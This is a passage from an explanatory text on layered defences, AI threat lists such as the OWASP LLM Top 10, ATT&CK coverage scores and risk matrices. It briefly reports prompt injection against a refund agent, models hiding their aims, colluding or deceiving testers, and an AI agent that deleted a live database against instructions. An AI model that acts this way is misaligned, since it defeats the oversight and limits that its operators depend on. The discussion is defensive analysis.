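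Plugging holes, the most popular answer in Perneger's quiz, can be a good or a poor investment. If the shop halves the misses that only its email filter makes, the share falls from 1.07% to about 1.04%. Plugging a hole that all three layers share reduces it much more, but the two kinds of hole look the same on the drawing.

To lower β, the shop could replace the AI model that checks each refund with a fixed rule in the payment tool, so that no refund can exceed the price of the order. The rule doesn't use the customer's email, so clever wording cannot affect it. The diagram would have the same number of slices after this change, so someone who compared the two versions would see no improvement.

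The estimate is crude, because it assumes that every layer misses the same share of emails and that a common cause defeats either all the layers or none. A real cause may defeat only two of the three. Layers can also fail together without sharing any parts, because some emails are hard to judge and a person and a computer may both get them wrong.

A diagram doesn't show β, but the shop could estimate it from its own records. With two layers that each miss 10%, it would collect 100 hostile emails that got past the filter and give them to the second layer. If the layers are independent, the second should miss about 10 of them. If β is 0.1, it should miss about 18. However, next year's emails may be different. Perneger notes that Reason's model emphasises chance rather than deliberate action. A fraudster doesn't have to wait for the holes to line up by chance, so an estimate of β based on ordinary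 mistakes may be much too low.

### One flood and several layers at Fukushima

A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and the cooling systems need electricity. Nuclear power stations therefore have several power sources. If the grid supply fails, diesel generators can take over, and batteries can keep essential equipment running for a time. On a Swiss cheese diagram, each power source would be a separate slice.

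On 11 March 2011, an earthquake off Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi power station. According to ICSF's summary of the International Atomic Energy Agency's findings, the emergency diesel generators, battery rooms and switchgear had no protection against such a flood. Switchgear routes electricity around the station, so a working generator may be useless without it. The resulting accident was the worst at a nuclear power station since Chernobyl, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

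In his foreword to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), director general Yukiya Amano describes two assumptions that closely match the arithmetic. People had assumed that a nuclear power station would never lose all electrical power for more than a short period, and had not considered a crisis at several reactors at once. Both assumptions would be reasonable if the sources of power failed independently and the reactors got into trouble separately, but one flood could affect all of them.

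The beta factor (β) depends on the hazard as well as on the equipment. Two generators in the same basement protect a power station well against an engine fault, because both engines are unlikely to break down on the same day. But a flood would probably disable both, so β is close to 1 for that hazard and the second generator adds almost no protection. An engineer who estimated β from years of engine-fault data would badly underestimate it for floods.

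An IAEA mission to Japan found "insufficient defence-in-depth provisions for tsunami hazards". According to SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, a summary by a British group that supports nuclear energy, the agency still considered layered defence valid but wanted more independence, redundancy and diversity in every layer. Redundancy means having more of the same equipment, diversity means having different kinds, and independence means that one event cannot affect all of it. A third generator in the same basement would add redundancy but not diversity or independence.

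Fukushima is strong evidence that layers can fail from a shared cause, but weak evidence that a diagram misled anybody. The nuclear industry had its own idea of layered defence before Wreathall brought the idea to Reason. Amano's explanation is instead that people in Japan widely assumed an accident on this scale was unthinkable. The operators accepted this assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. People could have held this mental model without any diagram.

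ICSF reports that the station's operator, TEPCO, had received higher estimates of how tall a tsunami might be. TEPCO took no interim measures, and the regulator did not require it to act promptly. A better diagram might have made the estimates harder to ignore, but someone would still have had to decide to spend money on protection.

### Layered defences for AI

People who work on AI safety used to talk mostly about finding a single solution to the alignment problem. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes a shift towards layered defence. In a 2025 paper on its technical approach to safety, Google DeepMind cited layered defence as a way to protect against people who misuse AI models. OpenAI lists it as a core principle. The Swiss cheese diagram in the *International AI Safety Report* has four layers, from training to society's ability to recover from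 harm.

Dung and Mai support this shift, since no known technique is reliable enough to depend on alone. But they want to know whether the techniques would fail under the same conditions. They compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail at once one time in ten billion. If their failures coincide perfectly, they all fail 10% of the time, which is worse than the single technique. At a β of 0.1, the common-cause formula gives the ten techniques a joint failure rate of 1%, the same as the single one.

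They examined seven techniques for making a model behave as its developers intend:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- AI feedback: another AI model rates the answers according to written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate: two AI models argue opposite sides of a question, and a person picks the winner.
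- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI models, and developers train a stronger model on the results.
- Representation engineering: researchers find activity inside a model that goes with a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it.
- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own.

Dung and Mai then asked which of these would break down under each of seven conditions. Their main results are:

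| Condition | Techniques that would be vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept a safer system that costs more or performs worse | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early in training to hide their aims | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
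| AI models collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over safely to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

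Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap and fit easily into the way developers already train models. They appear together in five of the seven rows. A company that uses all three could draw them as three slices, but Dung and Mai would expect many of the holes to be in the same places. For example, all three depend on someone or something that can judge the model's answers, so all three would work less well if judging turns out to be hard.

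Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, since only the last row contains both. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to one that fails less but shares the others' weaknesses. They don't know whether this pair would work in practice. To their knowledge, nobody has built debate into a highly capable general-purpose system.

The analysis is a set of judgements by two researchers, who call it exploratory. They judge whether a technique is vulnerable to a condition but not how likely the condition is, so nobody can calculate β from their analysis. They are also inconsistent about iterated amplification, listing hidden aims and collusion as not a problem in their table but writing in their text that they may be. They leave out monitoring and testing. Most of what they compare would fit inside the training layer of the *International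 AI Safety Report*'s drawing, and the other layers may have fewer weaknesses in common with training. But a model that hides its aims in training might also deceive testers.

The shop has no say in how the developer trains the model, but it can choose which defences to put around it. Buying the second checker from a different company may do less to avoid a shared weakness than it seems to. Yang found that different language models often miss the same dangerous actions, while a language model and a set of fixed rules mostly miss different ones. A difference in vendor is therefore poor evidence that two layers are independent. OpenAI also called for independent controls after an incident of its own in 2026.

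### Several slices from one model

Some practitioners make an earlier mistake, which is to count one layer of defence as several. In *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), Nathalie Baracaldo of IBM Research compares a large language model to a donut. The hole represents the model's security gap, which includes random errors and a tendency to ignore instructions. Developers can shrink the hole with further training or by making the model forget unwanted material, and Baracaldo calls the result a donut with sprinkles. She recommends these measures, but the improved model is still only one layer. She says some practitioners confuse it with the whole Swiss cheese model.

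Baracaldo is even more sceptical about written instructions to a model, such as "never share personal data". She calls these "Pretty Please" policies, because the model may not comply. In one incident, an AI agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to change anything. Baracaldo argues that access controls outside the model should have made the deletion impossible. She also advises against using a model to guard itself.

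Suppose the shop's staff train the refund agent to distrust instructions in emails, tell it in writing to follow the refund rules, and then train it again on examples of fraud. They draw three slices and assume each misses 10% of hostile emails, so they expect 0.1% to get through. If Baracaldo is right, they have only one layer. If that layer misses 10%, a hundred times as many will get through as they expect.

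Baracaldo doesn't say how many practitioners make this mistake, and her evidence comes from published tools and papers rather than from watching teams make decisions. She also offers a simpler explanation for the popularity of written instructions, that they are easy to write and use. Access controls take more work because somebody has to decide exactly what the agent may do and change the software to enforce it. A team may therefore choose written instructions because they are easier, and only afterwards describe them as layered defence.

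The shop can check its drawing by writing under each slice what that slice depends on. The same AI model may appear under several slices. A less obvious case is the supervisor who reviews refunds in the evening, who also depends on the model because she sees only the agent's written explanation of each refund. If she looked at the order and the customer's payment history instead, she would be much harder to mislead, and the shop would not have to buy another defence.

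## Threat lists and what they leave out

A Swiss cheese diagram shows defences as slices and the danger usually only as an arrow, whereas a threat list names the dangers. The people who choose what to name influence what everyone else defends against. For the best-known AI security lists, volunteers choose most of the entries by voting.

### How a threat gets onto the list

Jeff Williams, a founder of OWASP, wrote its first Top 10 for websites in 2001, when most developers knew little about web security. In spring 2023, the software executive Steve Wilson began collecting research on the security of large language models (LLMs). He used ChatGPT to summarise the research, then gave it a few entries from the web list and asked for a draft in the same format. The number ten therefore came from the web list, without anyone first counting the dangers. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*,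 a chapter of his book, Wilson recalls that he sent the draft to Williams without mentioning that a machine had written most of it, and that Williams encouraged him.

A team of nearly 500 experts then replaced the draft, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project, OWASP's branch for AI. It had more than 125 active contributors from AI developers, security companies, cloud providers, hardware makers and universities. The team brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 threats and cut these to ten in several rounds of voting. Smaller groups then revised each entry, and the public could comment.

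Besides the voting, somebody has to merge proposals that overlap. For the 2025 edition, volunteers proposed two separate entries about the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. In an OWASP newsletter (2024), the editor, Krishna Sankar, suggested dividing the subject among three existing entries, which would have left it without a heading of its own. It became the seventh entry instead, and it kept a heading in 2026 under a new name. The fault-tree experiments suggest that a separate heading makes a danger seem more important, so merging entries to tidy the list could affect budgets.

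Sankar also wanted the list to suit people with "high information overload and a low attention span". That is a good reason to stop at ten, but it has nothing to do with how many serious threats there are.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's guide to the current edition, gives these ranks:

| 2026 rank | Threat | What can go wrong | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Text or other input makes the model behave in ways its developer did not intend | 1 |
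| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The model reveals private data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A component from outside is faulty or malicious | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the training data or the model | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests use up too much computing power or money | 10 |
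| 7 | Misinformation | A wrong but believable answer leads to a bad decision | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract the system prompt or other hidden material | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attackers exploit the index in which the model looks up documents | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | 5 |

The online shop with the refund agent would find most of its risks here, but one row of its risk register, "Agent turns down valid refunds", has no obvious place. An agent that is too strict with honest customers isn't leaking data or following an attacker's instructions, so this is hardly a security problem.

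STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999, is based instead on the properties a secure system should have. It lists six threats, each the opposite of one of these properties: spoofing, tampering (the opposite of integrity), repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Engineers usually check each part of a system diagram for all six. Nobody has to vote on the list, and it doesn't go out of date when attackers change their methods, but it covers only the properties its designers chose. For example, an agent that uses its proper login to grant a foolish refund doesn't obviously fit any of the six threats.

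MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, drawn from real attacks and researchers' demonstrations. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its larger catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Catalogues like these grow only when somebody notices an attack and writes it up.

### When the vote and the incidents disagree

Until 2026, the LLM list was based on practitioners' judgement. For the new edition, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Wilson told ReversingLabs, another security vendor, that 6,639 of these had enough detail for automatic classifiers to sort.

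The practitioners' vote and the incident record differed most on two threats. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would have missed the top ten if only incidents had counted. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record. The project gave the vote three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter, so prompt injection stayed first and misinformation rose only from ninth to seventh.

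Some made-up scores show how much depends on the weights. Suppose prompt injection gets 95 points out of 100 from the vote and 15 from the incidents, while misinformation gets 30 and 90. With OWASP's weights, the totals are:

Prompt injection: 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 15 = 75

Misinformation: 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 90 = 45

With equal weights the totals would be 55 and 60, and misinformation would rank higher.

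The project leaders gave the incidents less weight because one noisy year of data could otherwise override the views of hundreds of practitioners. They attribute the low count for prompt injection to a "defence effect", meaning that companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database. This is plausible, since attackers still often succeed in tests. But the argument would keep prompt injection at the top whatever the record showed, because any low count could be explained by saying that the defences were working. A better test would be to compare companies with strong defences and companies with weak ones.

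OWASP's list for websites, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), relies more on data. Eight of its ten categories come from tests of more than 2.8 million applications, and the other two come from a survey of practitioners.

This method has the opposite problem. OWASP warns that the data mostly cover what testers can check automatically, and that it may take years before anyone can test for a new weakness at scale. Software supply chain failures, for instance, had the fewest occurrences in the data but the highest average scores for ease of attack and for impact, and survey respondents overwhelmingly voted them a top concern. A list based only on the data would have favoured weaknesses that toolmakers already knew how to detect.

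The Top 10's web categories are broad, but they contain only 248 of the 968 types of software weakness in MITRE's catalogue. Many of the other 720 may be rare or trivial, but a developer who reads only the Top 10 can't tell which.

### From a heading to a product

Someone at the shop could copy the ten headings into a spreadsheet and tick "prompt injection" because the shop has an email filter. An appendix to the 2026 edition maps its entries to nine other frameworks, which saves compliance staff a lot of work but also means that one doubtful tick can be repeated in several reports.

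The headings are useful to sellers too. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition within 48 hours. In the same announcement, it welcomed four industry sponsors and presented an expanded directory of security products, sorted under headings such as generative AI security and agentic security. A manager who finds a gap in her spreadsheet can easily find a product to buy.

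When the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released its threat list for agents, vendors themselves linked it to defences. One company named several threats from the list, said it had been preparing the industry for them, and then turned to its own product. Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, who served on the list's expert review board, said openly that the list was meant to guide attention, calling it a foundation "you can safely anchor your security attention to".

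Many of the people who write and review these lists work for companies that sell security. That is unsurprising for people who study attacks for a living, and it doesn't show that they bend the lists towards their products. Still, they have a natural reason to propose threats that existing products address during the brainstorming month, and may have no such reason to propose threats that call for giving an agent fewer powers.

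The 2026 text recommends giving agents fewer powers. It advises developers to assume that someone will fool the model and to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks". Someone reading only the headings may instead put most of the budget into stopping prompt injection, because it is ranked first. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that a developer working from the list should spend less on hardening the model's inputs and more on limiting what it can reach. FusionAuth sells software for managing logins and access, so it could profit from this advice, though the advice also follows from the text.

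On a checklist, all ten entries in the list for agents get one row each, though some have less evidence behind them than others. Sotiropoulos and colleagues attach a named incident to six of the ten. The other four are identity and privilege abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, and agents that talk people into approving harmful actions. These could be early warnings, or dangers that leave no clear trace. For example, a supervisor who approves a bad refund because the agent's explanation was persuasive may never discover the mistake.

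### What a covered cell means

MITRE ATT&CK is a threat list that has become the basis for a score. Version 11 of its matrix for company networks has 14 tactics, which are an attacker's aims, and 191 techniques, which are ways to achieve them. A detection rule raises an alarm when a particular kind of activity appears on a computer, and security companies label their rules with these techniques. A technique with at least one rule counts as covered, and the coverage score is the share of techniques that are covered.

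Buyers take the score seriously. In a 2020 survey, 57% of security professionals said they used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, tested whether it deserves this trust. They collected the rules of three commercial products in October 2022:

| Product | Labelled rules | Techniques covered | Coverage with high-risk rules only |
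|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 (55%) | No risk scores available |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 (52%) | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 (48%) | 26% |

The last column matters because staff often ignore or switch off rules that the vendor rates as low-risk. Without the low- and medium-risk rules, Splunk and Elastic lose about half their coverage. Every covered technique also counts equally in the score, even though Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique and roughly a tenth of techniques in these products had a single rule.

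ATT&CK describes techniques in general terms, but a rule catches only one way of carrying them out, so a single rule gives little protection. For example, one of Carbon Black's rules, labelled "indicator removal", detects someone using a particular Windows program to erase the computer's logs. An intruder who erases the logs with a different program won't set off that rule, but the technique still counts as covered.

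The products also often labelled the same threat with different techniques. Virkud and colleagues found 37 specific threats, such as pieces of malware or criminal groups, for which at least two products had rules. For 19 of them, no two products shared a label, and the labels matched completely for one. For the criminal group FIN7, the three products used 14 technique labels between them with no overlap.

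Products sometimes labelled similar rules differently. Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of a program that looks up internet addresses, but Elastic's label implies that the intruder wants to control the computer, while Splunk's implies that the intruder is stealing data. Virkud and colleagues consider both labels reasonable. Even so, an investigator could draw a different conclusion about the same attack depending on which product the company had bought.

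A blank cell on a coverage chart is no more reliable than a covered one. *Sigma*, a set of rules that volunteers maintain, scored 79% in the 2022 comparison. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that by 2026 Sigma's main set had 3,110 rules, 348 of them labelled with a tactic but no technique. A count of techniques misses all 348, though each may catch real attacks. In April 2026 the maintainers updated their labels to a new version of ATT&CK that splits one tactic in two. Any chart of coverage by tactic would have changed that day, even though the rules could detect exactly what they could before.

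The three commercial products all lacked a rule for the same 53 of the 191 techniques. Virkud and colleagues read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques to find out why. For 21 of them, the available detection methods don't work well, often because they would raise too many false alarms. Others happen where the products can't detect them, such as when an attacker studies a company's social media pages without touching its computers. A vendor could raise its score by writing poor rules for some of these techniques, but its customers would have to deal with the false alarms.

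So the engineers who write the rules seem not to have written them just to fill the matrix, even though their marketing departments had a reason to want it full. All three left about half the cells empty, and they favoured similar techniques, probably because the same things are feasible to detect. The list had more influence on buyers. A company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its customers often chose products by their advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". This is one company's impression, but it is among the few direct reports of a list influencing purchases.

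MITRE advises people not to treat the matrix as a bingo card. Virkud and colleagues mostly blame the market for this use, because vendors need a sales pitch, consultants need advice to give and buyers need a way to compare products. A buyer who owned all three products would cover 138 techniques, or 72%. A consultant could present this as a clear improvement on 55% without knowing whether the extra products would catch any more attacks.

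### The large pipe break and the small leak

Nuclear regulators relied on a short list long before computer security practitioners did. In the United States, a company that wanted to build a reactor had to show that the plant could survive a set of imagined "design-basis accidents". The large pipe break received the most attention. In this accident, the biggest pipe carrying cooling water snaps, the water rushes out within seconds, and emergency pumps must flood the reactor before the fuel melts.

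Engineers concentrated on a break in the largest pipe, sensibly reasoning that pumps able to replace the water lost through it could surely handle a smaller break.

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led for the government, gave reasons to look beyond large pipe breaks. Rasmussen's team estimated that the smallest class of pipe break would happen about once in 1,000 years of operating a reactor, ten times as often as a large break. For the type of reactor later involved at Three Mile Island, small breaks contributed more to the risk of a melted core than large ones did. Mistakes by operators and maintenance staff were also important.

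In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis criticised the study for understating its uncertainty. But it also complained that regulators and researchers were still giving too little priority to small breaks, human error and transients (disturbances such as the loss of a pump). In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours, so it had the same effect as a small break in the cooling system. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut the flow because a misleading water level made them think the system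 was too full. About half of the core melted.

The Kemeny Commission (1979), which President Carter appointed to investigate the Three Mile Island accident, concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people had not made mistakes. It then asked why they had made them. The industry had concentrated on large breaks, which happen so fast that machines must respond, and had therefore focused on equipment. But a small leak develops slowly and leaves decisions to the operators. The commission criticised the belief that plants could be "people-proof".

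Training had followed the same priorities. The commission judged it adequate for normal operation but found that it gave too little attention to serious accidents. The operators' training simulator could not reproduce the conditions they faced that morning. There had also been a warning in 1977, when operators at another plant cut off emergency cooling in similar circumstances and escaped serious damage. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors urged his colleagues to send operators clear instructions, but the company still had not done so when Three Mile Island failed thirteen months later.

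This is better evidence than the Fukushima case that a picture of danger misdirected defences, because the commission had testimony and documents and traced the gaps in training to the accidents that people had studied. It doesn't establish that the list was the cause, since faith in equipment may explain both the choice of accidents and the poor training, and the engineer's warning got lost inside a company. But the list's priorities clearly stayed the same despite good evidence against them, as Rasmussen's figures had been public for more than three years.

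The large-break rules still helped, because the containment building, which engineers had designed to withstand the pressure from such a break, kept most of the radioactive material inside. But the assumption that preparing for the worst case covers the lesser ones proved wrong. After the accident, plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first working out which accident they were having.

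### Four risks and the record of incidents

The most influential short list for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, is in the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must always assess four "systemic risks":

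- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm: a model helps someone to cause an attack or an accident.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model makes sophisticated attacks on computer systems easier, including attacks on infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

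Companies had already been writing lists of their own. The versions that three leading developers published in 2025 were OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September). Their main categories overlap heavily with the code:

| Danger | EU code | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
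| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Under investigation | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | No separate heading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control or misalignment | Yes | Research category | No separate threshold | Yes, exploratory |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Manipulation shows how much these lists depend on their writers' decisions. OpenAI's earlier framework tracked persuasion, but the April 2025 version dropped it and left the subject to the company's usage rules and other policies. Within five months, the EU code and Google DeepMind had both put manipulation on their lists. The danger can hardly have fallen and risen so quickly. OpenAI kept defences against it but moved them out of the process that can delay a model's release.

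Databases of AI incidents contain a very different mixture. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies heavily on news reports. Its entries include voice-cloning scams, fake sexual images, self-driving car crashes, wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors, and chatbots that gave dangerous advice. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. OWASP collected its incidents partly from software vulnerability reports, and misinformation was near the top there too.

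Two of the code's four risks have some precedent in these records. Criminals have used AI models to break into companies, and political campaigns have used fake audio and video, though most of these cases are much smaller than the code's definitions require. The records contain no case of mass harm from a weapon that an AI model helped to build. Wrongful arrests and fake sexual images are real harms, but none of the four risks covers them.

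The mismatch alone doesn't show that developers have the wrong list. A database of past harm can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and counting entries ignores severity, so a pandemic would count the same as a rude chatbot. News editors also decide what gets recorded. Other rules, such as data protection, product safety and discrimination law, cover many of the everyday harms, while the code deals with what the most capable models make newly possible.

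Incident records are a better guide to some of the four risks than to others, because small incidents are not always early versions of severe ones. Three Mile Island showed that a stuck valve, like a snapped pipe, can lead to a melted core, so records of stuck valves carried information about the worst outcome. An agent that ignores a limit on its permissions may likewise be a small case of loss of control, and a developer who files the incident under "product bug" could miss the connection. A developer can learn much less about biological weapons from a voice-cloning scam.

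### What a short list is good for

The refund shop has no security department. For a business like that, a list of ten headings with examples and remedies is far better than nothing, and it gives the business something to demand from suppliers. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, another member of the agent list's review board, called the list a "shared language". People can use the same words to mean different things, as with the labels for FIN7, but even a disputed term gives them something to correct.

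Threat lists may raise standards. OWASP added "insecure design" to its list of web security risks in 2021 and reports noticeable improvements since then in how the industry plans for threats. But OWASP doesn't compare companies that used the list with companies that didn't, so other causes, such as better tools, could explain the change.

Short lists are most valuable for severe harms that have never happened. A company that buys defences only after incidents will spend nothing to guard against biological weapons until it is too late, and competitors may undercut a company that spends voluntarily. Requiring every signatory to assess the same four risks reduces some of that competitive pressure. A list of 40 would give each developer more room to choose the convenient ones.

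A minimum list of threats becomes a problem when people treat it as the whole plan. The EU code tries to prevent this by requiring developers to look for systemic risks beyond the four it names. But this open-ended duty may be as easy to neglect as "all other problems" on the car fault tree. The four already have tests, specialist staff and rival companies' results to compare, while someone who suspects a fifth has to show that it exists before anyone will pay for a test.

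## Risk registers, risk matrices and the scores that set priorities

Unlike a threat list, a risk register scores each danger. The board will probably discuss the rows with the highest scores and may never reach the rest, so a scoring mistake can lead it to fund the wrong defence.

### How people make a register row

Staff start a row by naming the risk. At the online shop with the refund agent, one row is "Agent pays refunds that the rules forbid". That name covers two different events. Suppose that each year the agent wrongly pays about 100 refunds of £20, which costs the shop about £2,000. Suppose there is also a 5% chance each year that a fraudster finds a trick that works on every order and takes £50,000 in one night. The expected loss from the theft is 0.05 × £50,000 = £2,500 a year.

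The row holds one likelihood and one severity. If the staff are thinking of the small mistakes, they might enter 4 for likelihood and 2 for severity, which multiply to 8. If they are thinking of the theft, they might enter 2 and 5, which multiply to 10.

The scores are close, but the two events need different defences. A weekly check on a sample of refunds would catch many of the small mistakes, but would reveal the theft days too late. A cap on the agent's total refunds per night would contain the theft, but would prevent almost none of the small mistakes. The staff's choice of which event the row stands for therefore largely determines which defence they choose.

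Next, they find the row's cell in the risk matrix, where the colour shows how urgent the risk is. They assign the row to an owner, here Finance, who chooses a response. The usual options are to avoid the risk (the agent no longer makes payments), reduce it, pay an insurer to take it on, or accept it.

After adding a defence, the owner often scores the row again. *Risk matrices*, a paper from the University of Ballarat in Australia, lists this as a common use of a matrix, along with ranking risks and justifying proposals. The new score is supposed to show that the defence works. Finance might introduce the weekly check and lower the likelihood from 4 to 2, which halves the score. But unless somebody counts the wrong refunds before and after, the new score reflects only what Finance expects the check to achieve.

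### How a matrix can put the smaller risk first

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Tony Cox (2008) worked out how well a matrix can rank risks when everyone scores them perfectly. He notes that national and international standards had encouraged organisations to adopt matrices, but little research had tested whether they improve decisions.

Take the simplest possible grid, with two rows and two columns. Likelihood and loss both run from 0 to 1, and the grid splits each at 0.5. A risk is "low" if both numbers are below 0.5, "medium" if one is above and "high" if both are. Multiplying the two numbers gives the expected loss:

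| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2025 | Low |
| B | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.055 | Medium |

Risk A is nearly four times as large as risk B, but a company that follows the ratings will deal with B first. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this error risk inversion.

The grid can even do worse than chance. Suppose that a company's risks all have a likelihood and a loss that add up to 0.75, so that the more likely ones do less damage. For a "low" risk, both numbers are between 0.25 and 0.5, and their product is always more than 0.125. For a "medium" risk, one number is above 0.5 and the other is below 0.25, so their product is always less than 0.125. Every "medium" risk is then smaller than every "low" one. Someone who used the grid to pick the larger of a "low" and a "medium" risk would always be wrong, while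 a coin toss would be right half the time.

Cox invented that pattern to make a point. Real risks would fit it less neatly, but they tend in the same direction because small mishaps are much more common than disasters.

Adding cells reduces the errors but can't remove them. Cox proved a theorem about this, which Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for project managers. One reasonable requirement is that every risk in a red cell be larger than every risk in a green cell. A red cell in the lowest likelihood column can't meet this requirement, because the column includes likelihoods close to zero. Some risks in that cell would have almost no expected loss and would be smaller than some of the green ones.

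A consistent risk matrix can never rate a very rare catastrophe red. If the lowest probability band is "less than 1 in 500", a disaster with a chance of 1 in 600 falls in the same band as an equally severe one with a chance of 1 in a billion, so the designer must either underrate the first or overrate the second.

Multiplying the scores causes another problem. In many registers each step on a scale stands for a much larger jump than the numbers 1 to 5 suggest. In the UK's National Risk Register, each likelihood band is five times as likely as the one below. If severity rises in the same way, these three rows compare as follows, with a row that scores 1 on both scales counting as 1 unit of expected loss:

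| Likelihood | Severity | Multiplied score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 625 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 125 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 625 |

The row that scores 5 is five times as dangerous as the row that scores 6, and as dangerous as the row that scores 9. Adding the likelihood and severity scores instead of multiplying them would put these rows in the right order.

Cox also points out that even a correct ranking of risks does not show how best to spend a budget. Suppose the shop has £9,000. It could spend it all on its highest risk and prevent £5,000 of expected losses a year, or spend £3,000 on each of three lower risks and prevent £4,000 a year from each, for a total of £12,000. To choose between these plans, the shop needs to know what each defence costs and how much harm it prevents, and neither the matrix nor the scores include those figures.

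### Experiments on labels and colours

Cox assumed that people read the matrix correctly. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in two online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. Participants saw two imaginary flood risks and answered questions such as which of two projects had reduced the likelihood of a flood more. The likelihood bands came from the National Risk Register.

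The first experiment compared a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the dangerous corner, and a short paragraph of text. People answered an average of between 7 and 8 of the 18 harder questions correctly with each version. Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the text, and the difference was small.

In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the numbers on the axes. Some people saw levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times as large as the one before. People who saw the 1 to 5 labels got 7.6 of the 18 questions right on average, while those who saw the larger numbers got 10.4.

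People could read the answers to a few questions, such as how many times more likely one risk was than another, directly from the larger numbers. But most of the advantage remained when Sutherland and colleagues excluded those questions. People had read that the steps were fivefold but still reasoned as if they were equal, unless they saw a reminder on the axis.

Participants in both experiments also chose between making a flood less likely and making it less damaging, at the same cost. They slightly preferred reducing the damage, and no change to the matrix affected this preference.

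Colour can change which defence people prefer. *Do colored cells in risk matrices affect decision-making and risk perception?* (Proto, Recchia and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised studies in which people chose between ways to reduce a risk or said how much they would pay for one. People favoured improvements that moved a risk from one colour to another over similar improvements that left its colour unchanged. A leaflet from the University of Cambridge's Winton Centre, where the researchers worked, adds that people who were good with numbers were the most likely to do this, and they are also the people most likely to use risk matrices at work.

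At the shop, a £3,000 payment limit might move one risk from deep red to just short of amber, while a £3,000 poster campaign moves another from just inside amber to green. The limit reduces risk far more, but only the poster campaign changes a colour on the board's slide. The centre recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.
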